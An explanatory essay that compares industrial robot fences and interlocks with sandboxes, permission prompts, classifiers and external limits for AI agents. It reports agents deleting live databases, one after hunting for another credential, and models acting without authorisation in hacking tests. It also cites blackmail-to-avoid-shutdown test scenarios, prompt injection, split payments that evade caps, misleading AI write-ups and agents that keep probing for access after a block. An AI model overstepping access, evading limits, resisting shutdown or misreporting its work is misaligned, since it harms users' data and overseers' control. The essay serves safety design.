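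The agents' access to company systems grew at the same time. Anthropic wrote in spring 2026 that a year earlier it would have rejected "out of hand" giving Claude enough access to take down one of Anthropic's internal services. Such access had since become routine. Anthropic argues that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do has kept growing. It thinks the work agents can now do justifies the risk if developers can cap the damage.

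Agents also operate web browsers, where any page may contain instructions planted by an attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 such attacks ten times each. None succeeded against Anthropic's newest models when an automatic check screened their actions. About 6 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar check. OpenAI released a new version of its check shortly afterwards.

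Some agents now work for hours with nobody watching. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who started one at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m., and in the morning the engineer found three proposed code changes. An agent can't work this way if it has to stop and ask permission before each command.

### What routine approval does to the safeguard

In March 2026 Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent. Anthropic infers that many people approve by reflex.

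The approval rate alone cannot establish this, because if only one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9 per cent of them. Other figures in the August article are better evidence. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented to them, so they do object when a question seems worth answering. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off entirely.

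The best evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing harmful ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

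The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose own data is at stake. That could explain a low refusal rate overall, but it explains the decline within a session less well, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

Like a permission prompt, a restart switch outside a robot cell relies on a person, but the worker presses it after a stop, when they have a reason to check the cell and can look inside it. A developer who has approved 50 harmless commands has learned that approving is almost always right. Each safe prompt therefore makes the next dangerous one a little easier to miss, so adding prompts can leave the user less protected.

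Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 per cent, because the agent needed approval only for actions that crossed the sandbox's boundary. At that rate, a session that would have had 100 prompts would have 16. If the experiment is a fair guide, the user would still be in the more attentive part of the session when a dangerous request came, but most testers approved the request even in that part.

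Anthropic's other approach is auto mode, in which a trained classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks actions that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. It does not read the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decisions. In the experiment with the testers, it blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands.

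In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a request to "clean up" code might not cover erasing its history.

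Auto mode probably protects a tired user better than permission prompts do. But it uses a trained model as the safeguard, which robot manufacturers have practical and legal reasons to avoid. Anthropic describes the classifier as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one, and recommends that people review risky changes to live infrastructure themselves.

### Two agents that deleted live data

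On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test copy of the system when a credential did not match. It searched for another and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses at Railway, the company that hosted the data, but the token also allowed deletion. The agent used it to delete a storage volume, apparently assuming that the volume belonged to the test system. This single request took nine seconds and removed the live database and the backups stored with it.

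One of the agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Nothing outside the model enforced that rule, and it did not mention databases. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model listed the principles it had violated. The list is good evidence that the model could state the rules, but it does not reliably explain why the model deleted the volume, because a model can write a convincing explanation after any event.

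Railway's account differs from Crane's on token permissions and data recovery. Crane wrote that every token had full authority and that the company had restored its service from a three-month-old backup. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed, though the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious, and that Railway later recovered all the data. The accounts differ on recovery because Crane posted about 30 hours after the deletion, before Railway had recovered the data. Each side had reason to stress the other's share of the blame.

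They agree that the token allowed far more than its purpose required and that Railway carried out the deletion at once. The request would have failed if the token had been limited to web addresses, or if a sandbox had hidden the file containing it. Railway's website already let users reverse a deletion for 48 hours, and the company has since extended this delay to requests from programs. The delay would have reduced the harm to an interruption, though it would not have prevented the deletion.

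The other case happened two months earlier, with a person watching. Alexey Grigorev, who runs a platform for online courses, tells the story in the newsletter alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a new website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers. Terraform relies on a state file listing what already exists. The steps were roughly these:

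1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and started creating duplicates.
2. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates.
3. During the clean-up, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder over. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform.
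4. The agent announced that deleting everything through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler", and ran the command.

The command deleted the platform's servers, its database and every visible backup. The hosting company, Amazon Web Services, found a hidden copy and restored the database 24 hours later, including a table with more than 1.9 million rows.

Only an instruction limited the agent to removing duplicates. Grigorev saw the agent's announcement and let it continue because it seemed logical to remove things with the program that had made them. Reading the command more carefully would not have helped much, because the danger came from a file that had changed without Grigorev noticing. The agent had advised keeping the two projects separate, but Grigorev had refused in order to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Separate accounts would have prevented the agent from reaching the course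 platform.

Afterwards Grigorev turned on deletion protection, stored backups outside Terraform's control and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. Anyone with sufficient access can turn deletion protection off, so it works as an interlock only if the agent's credentials do not allow the agent to do so.

Replit's programming agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and Replit then made a similar change. SaaStr, the customer's site, reports that within 72 hours Replit's chief executive announced an automatic separation between test and live databases.

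All three companies responded by changing what an agent could reach or what its users could undo. In the two cases with first-hand accounts, the agent did the damage while repairing something, though two cases are too few to show how often this happens. Many workers injured by robots were also repairing something at the time.

### An agent behind a machine's own interlocks

Some agents now operate physical equipment, where developers can reuse safeguards built for people. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on experience at the Advanced Photon Source, an American X-ray laboratory, to advise developers not to rely on the agent to enforce physical safety. They say the limits should be in the equipment's built-in software or its control library, or failing that in the tool the agent calls, and that an operator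 must be able to take over at any moment.

*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind of arrangement on a machine that makes X-ray mirrors by depositing very thin layers of material on glass in a vacuum chamber. An agent running Claude models had to produce 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. It wrote the recipes, which set the order and duration of the steps, and sent them to the machine's control software.

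That software offered 17 tools in three tiers. Twelve could only read the machine's state, four could check, upload, start or abort a recipe, and one could command a device directly. The agent's key covered the first two tiers, and the software checked the key on every request. The machine's interlocks blocked the same actions for the agent as for people using the buttons on the operators' panels.

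The first session deposited nothing. The next two mirrors had layer pairs about 20 per cent too thick because the laboratory's recorded rate for carbon was wrong. After receiving the measurements, the agent corrected its timings, and the following two mirrors came within 2.26 and 0.79 per cent of the target, inside the 3 per cent limit the researchers had set in advance.

Penkov and colleagues report several errors that the safeguards missed. The machine ran one entire recipe with no glass in the holder, because the operator had forgotten to load it and no sensor checked. It also accepted the recipe that made the layers 20 per cent too thick and a deposition time that left the base layer about a third too thin. The interlocks protect the machine and contain no information about what makes a good mirror, so the researchers found these errors by measuring the results. Before the runs, they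 had also discovered that the labels for the argon and nitrogen valves were swapped in the machine's settings, which no interlock could have detected. A robot's safety controller likewise cannot detect that it has been given the wrong gripper length.

Some rules were only in writing, including limits on how quickly the power could rise and a requirement for a person to authorise new materials. Once, when the machine blocked the agent's uploads because an operator had it under local control, the agent kept checking for access instead of stopping as instructed, but the block stayed in place.

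The experiment scored only four mirrors, all from one machine. The team had planned to make another from a human-written recipe for comparison but never did, so the results do not show whether the agent did as well as a person would have. Penkov also owns the company that sells the control software, although the paper lists that software's faults in detail.

No one deliberately attacked the safeguards in the coating experiment, either. Researchers who attacked a similar safety filter on a quantum-physics machine ran 1,932 hostile scripts against it and found that they could evade one of its stages. The coating experiment therefore gives some support for putting an agent behind existing interlocks to protect against its mistakes, but very little for using them to protect against someone who has taken control of the agent.

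## Does the precedent carry over? The argument premise by premise

The history of industrial robots suggests a rule for software agents. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Fences protected people whatever the robot's task program did.
2. Where fences came down, other limits that did not depend on the task program replaced them.
3. Software agents leaving their sandboxes resemble robots leaving their cells in the respects that matter.
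4. Software agents should therefore leave their sandboxes only as far as comparable limits are in place.

For an agent, leaving the sandbox means gaining access to files, accounts or services that people rely on.

Other writers have made parts of this comparison. *What SCADA taught me about AI systems*, a short personal note, compares coding agents with SCADA, the software that operators use to monitor and control industrial equipment. Industrial systems separate permission to read a sensor from permission to command a machine, and the note recommends the same division for agents. It also warns that SCADA relies on a more explicit model of the process than language models have. Feng and colleagues, who cover only physical robots, divide the history of robot safety into three stages: preventing faults in industrial robots, limiting contact with collaborative ones, and dealing with the decisions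 of robots that AI models control. In their account, each stage adds to the earlier ones.

Neither work sets out the four steps. Steps 1 and 2 summarise robot standards and practice, but step 3 and the conclusion are new inferences that no standard or accident record supports.

Steps 1 and 2 describe what engineers did, while step 4 is about what developers ought to do. The conclusion therefore also needs the premise that replacing fences with limits was a good policy, and that more people would have been hurt if the fences had been removed without adding limits. The support for this premise comes from measurements of stopping distance and contact force, because the injury records are too sparse.

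### Did fences protect people whatever the program did?

Fences protected people who stood outside them, as long as the fence was complete. They did much less to protect maintenance workers, who were inside the fence when many of the recorded deaths happened. The first premise therefore supports sandboxes only as protection for what is outside them, and only while they are closed.

A sandbox can also be open without its builders knowing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

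A gap in a fence is visible, but an open network connection looks the same as a closed one until a program uses it. Developers therefore have to test a sandbox before relying on it, for example by trying to reach an outside server from inside.

### Does a gentler robot count against the second premise?

Monitored standstill, hand-guided control, and speed and separation monitoring fit the second premise well, because a safety controller enforces them without taking commands from the task program. Power and force limiting fits less well, because it relies not only on a safety controller but also on features of the robot itself, such as low mass, which ISO prefers to any added safeguard. A critic could say that some fences came down because engineers made the robot itself less dangerous, so AI developers should focus on building a better-behaved model.

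However, a robot arm's low mass, such as 16 kilograms of moving parts, does not depend on its task program either. Low mass caps the harm a movement can do, whereas training a model makes harmful actions rarer but no less harmful. A light arm is more like a model that cannot do much damage, perhaps because it lacks the skill to break into other computers.

Limited ability may currently be the main protection against the worst outcomes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, or models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that conclusion for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause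 a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing.

A model's limited ability is a less durable protection than a robot's light arm, because the arm doesn't get heavier after installation, while developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones. Weaker models also make more mistakes in ordinary work.

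The critic's better reply is that the prompt may correspond to the robot's task program and the trained model to its body, because an agent's prompt changes with every job while its model stays the same. The model's good character would then be a built-in safety feature, like an arm's low mass. This comparison works only if trained behaviour persists in untested situations, as an arm's mass does.

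### How far trained behaviour carries over

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. They put the model in fictional scenarios where it had a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in three such tests. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, often parts of words.

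| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also reason about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

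Training on examples of good behaviour had little effect unless the examples included good reasons. Conversations in which the model advised a user were the most efficient training material, although they were the least like the test because the user had to make the difficult choice and the model had no tools to act with.

Training on scenarios like the test improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so it could hide a problem without solving it. The model trained on advice did better in a broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone, but they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests do not cover.

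Two other studies bear on whether training carries over. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations and on larger models. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues found that two models given the same fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of good behaviour they had learned from beforehand. A developer therefore cannot predict a model's values from its last round of training alone, whereas an integrator can weigh a robot arm without knowing how it was made.

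Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often affected only a narrow range of situations. Lindsey also reports that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a human or automated monitor to read.

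Lindsey's view is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, because training can carry over to some new situations but not others. But a company deciding whether to give an agent an administrator's key needs to know whether the training will carry over to the situations the agent will meet.

Behaviour outside Anthropic's own tests gives further reason for caution. Anthropic had applied the methods of Kutasov and colleagues to its production models since Claude Opus 4.5. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, nevertheless took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking test. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body running the test, had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking,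 so the rate is weak evidence about how an agent would behave doing office work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) blames this and the earlier incidents on poor operational security, but also on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Testing could in principle supply stronger evidence. ISO expects most robots' safety functions to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent misbehaves in fewer than one task in a million, a developer would need to run about three million tasks without a failure. Simulation makes that many tests possible, but the result applies only to the kinds of task simulated, and an attacker can look for a kind that was not.

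Trained character is therefore a poor analogy for low mass, so the objection does not refute the second premise. The critic is still right that external limits were not the only reason fences came down, since engineers also made contact safer by changing the robots.

### Where agents differ from robots

The third premise has more serious problems, the first being that harm from software is hard to measure. ISO could set contact limits for robots because instruments can measure force, but deleted records, leaked passwords and misleading emails have no common unit. Even the number of database rows affected is a poor measure, because ten thousand deleted rows might be test data, while one altered row might hide a patient's allergy. Developers can still sort harms into broad classes, as Anthropic does by treating reversible and irreversible threats separately. Payments are easier to limit than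 most actions because money is easy to measure.

Some harm comes from the content of a message. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails colleagues about the change, revealing the reason. Every tool works properly and the email goes to the right people, so a limit on the number or destination of emails would not have prevented this.

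Another difference is prompt injection, in which text that a software agent reads contains instructions that it then follows. A metal casting handled by a robot cannot do this. Hardware faults also occur by chance, whereas an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99 per cent of attacks and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

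Unlike a robot arm that meets a steel stop, an agent may also look for another route when a limit blocks it. The agent at PocketOS, for example, searched for another credential. Limits on agents therefore need to be tested by people trying to get round them, as well as checked for ordinary faults.

Speed matters too. Speed and separation monitoring works because a robot needs a known distance to stop. For an agent, the corresponding quantity is the number of actions it can take before someone stops it:

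actions before stopping = actions per second × seconds needed to notice and cut off access

If a system's monitor takes a minute to react, an agent sending 5 requests a second can send 300 before being stopped. This might be acceptable if the requests only read public web pages. If a single request can delete a database, as at PocketOS, the check has to come before the action.

Copying makes faults harder to contain because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses from the start, whereas the brakes on different robots wear out at different times. An attacker who finds words that mislead one copy can try them on all the others.

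These differences weaken the third premise most for open-ended work, such as writing emails or managing servers, and less for actions that another program can check completely before they happen.

### What software has and factories lack

Harm is also sometimes easier to undo in software than in a factory. Feng and colleagues point out that physical actions are typically irreversible. A company can restore a deleted database table, however, if it has a recent copy that the agent could not reach. For some actions, such a copy limits harm more than padding does on a robot's arm.

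A developer can also easily rehearse a job thousands of times by running an agent against a copy of a database, whereas an integrator measures contact forces in a few of the worst positions. But the copy may differ from the live system in some important way, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its risk assessment that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

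The third advantage is that detailed records are easy to keep. An agent's log can include every request it sends and every reply, far more detail than the Ohio injury claims contained. When investigating the incidents in misconfigured tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. Developers can also count tasks in such logs and calculate a rate of harm, which robot researchers have seldom managed to do.

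Logs do not prevent the harm they record, and people can overlook what is in them. Anthropic did not discover an incident from January 2026 until August or later, because an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set from runs with internet access.

### Hazard analysis for an agent's tools

Developers have to work out what could go wrong before they can decide which limits an agent needs. Doshi and colleagues propose using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for this. Engineers in aviation and other high-risk fields use STPA to identify accidents that could arise from the way parts interact, even when each part works as intended.

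Their calendar agent has three tools, which list events, update an event and send an email. The analysis goes roughly like this:

1. Identify everyone the agent affects, including people who do not use it. Here they are the user and the other people at each event.
2. Ask what each of them values, then turn each value into a possible loss. The user could lose privacy, and the others could miss a change of time.
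3. Find the actions that could cause each loss, such as putting private information in an email.
4. Decide which losses are serious enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each.
5. Turn each requirement into a precise rule that a program can check.

One resulting rule forbids emails that contain information private to anyone but the recipient. Another requires the agent to email every attendee immediately after changing an event. A program outside the agent would check each tool call before it ran. Depending on the rules, the program could block the call, allow it, require another call to follow or ask the user. Users would see fewer prompts because the program would ask them only about uncertain or important cases.

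The privacy rule partly answers the objection about meaning. If the calendar labels the clinic appointment as private, the program can keep the appointment's title from colleagues without any information about what the clinic treats. But this depends on correct labels, and some tools come from outside companies. A model also uses all the text in its input, so once that includes the private title, any email the model writes might reveal it. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model while it writes.

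Strict rules can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues mention the cautious option of blocking all email after the agent has listed the events. But the agent must list events to find a clash, so blocking email then would stop the notices that the other rule requires.

Doshi and colleagues described the system in Alloy, a language for formal models, and used its analyser to search every sequence of steps up to a set length for such problems. The search quickly found ways for private data to leak without the rules, but found none once the rules were added. The agent could still reschedule events and notify people. This shows that the rules work in the model, but the researchers had not yet built a program that checks a real agent's calls.

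They focus on agents that do one task, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything. ISO similarly decided that only an application, not a robot by itself, could be collaborative. General coding agents, such as those that deleted live databases, are the hardest to analyse in this way.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company has an agent that reads emailed invoices, matches them to purchase orders and pays them from the company's bank account. It might pay an invoice twice, pay the wrong amount, or send money to a fraudster who claims that a supplier has changed banks. Each of the four methods for sharing space with a robot has a counterpart that the payment system can enforce whatever the model outputs.

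The counterpart of monitored standstill is a pause. When an employee starts editing a supplier's record, the payment system blocks the agent's payments to that supplier until the employee saves the changes. This prevents the agent from using a half-edited record, but it doesn't help if the saved record is wrong. A pause is also less useful here than in a factory, because a robot mainly endangers people who come near it, while an agent can pay a fraudster when nobody else is using the system.

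For new suppliers and changed bank details, the company could let a person lead, as in hand-guided control. The agent gathers the documents and fills in the form, but only an employee can send the payment, using their own credentials. Unlike a worker guiding a robot arm, who can feel where it is going, the employee may see only what the agent has written. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI write-ups sometimes convince reviewers that a system has accomplished something it has not. The employee should therefore ignore the agent's summary and phone the supplier on a number already on file. The company should also reserve this step for unusual payments, because people who approve hundreds of requests stop reading them carefully.

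The counterpart of speed and separation monitoring is to narrow the agent's permissions as it gets closer to something sensitive. Closeness can't be measured in metres in software, so the company needs a substitute, such as whether the agent has read text from outside. Once it has opened an invoice, it may draft a payment but not send one. A simple program then compares the supplier, account number and amount with the purchase order, and releases the payment only if they match. Instructions hidden in the invoice cannot change this comparison. But the check would miss a false account number that was already in the company's records, or an invoice for goods that never arrived.

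Caps and reversible payments correspond to power and force limiting. The company has to be careful about what it caps, because a limit on each transfer doesn't limit the total. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave agents a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting payments to avoid it. In one example, a model refused to transfer $2,000 when it had no tools, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had them.

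The experiment is weak evidence of how often current agents would do this, because it used two old models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, and they behaved differently in two versions of the bank that should have looked identical to them. But a cap on each payment leaves this loophole open even if agents seldom use it. If the invoice agent can make one payment a minute for eight hours a day, and the company runs ten copies, together they can make 4,800 payments a day without breaking the cap.

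| Cap | Most that ten copies could pay in a day |
|---|---|
| $1,000 per payment | $4,800,000 |
| $1,000 per payment and $5,000 a day for each copy | $50,000 |
| $1,000 per payment and $5,000 a day for the whole account | $5,000 |

The company could also hold each payment for 24 hours so that an employee can cancel it, but this works only if someone checks the held payments. If a fraud goes unnoticed for 30 days, even the tightest cap in the table allows a loss of $150,000. Caps also don't prevent harm that involves no payment. The agent could email confidential prices to a competitor, or fail to pay a supplier that then stops deliveries.

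The company could prevent the leak by taking away the agent's email tool, which would put back part of the fence.

### Keep the fence, use limits or trust the model?

Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, distinguishes controlling what an AI wants from controlling the options available to it. Fences and limits both control options, while relying on a model's character means relying on what it wants.

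The case for keeping the fence is strongest where a mistake would be irreversible and nobody has a good way to limit the damage. Doshi and colleagues accept that some high-stakes settings may call for very little autonomy, or no agent at all. Factories still use fences too, and most of the robots they buy are conventional. But a fence also prevents useful work. If the invoice agent could only read and draft, an employee would have to send every payment, including hundreds that the agent could have sent safely after a simple check.

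Good character can guide an agent in situations that fences and limits don't cover. Limits apply only to what someone has foreseen and can check, but a model with good judgment might notice that an email would embarrass a colleague even though no rule forbids it. Limits may also become less reliable as agents get better at finding loopholes, and then it would matter a great deal whether an agent was inclined to look for them.

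It is hard to know when a model's character is good enough. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Carlsmith would start by making sure an AI follows instructions on safe inputs, where it has no real opportunity to go rogue. Fences and limits help create such conditions, so they are useful even to someone who expects to rely on character later.

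Replacing the fence with limits works best when a separate program can check an action in advance and someone can undo it afterwards. The conclusion of the four-step argument therefore applies to only some of what an agent does, because comparable limits don't exist for the rest. The company could let the invoice agent pay known suppliers under a daily cap but not change their bank details. If the agent also emails suppliers, the company can withhold confidential data from it, but what it writes will depend mostly on the model's training. The company would have to decide whether it could accept the worst email the agent might send.
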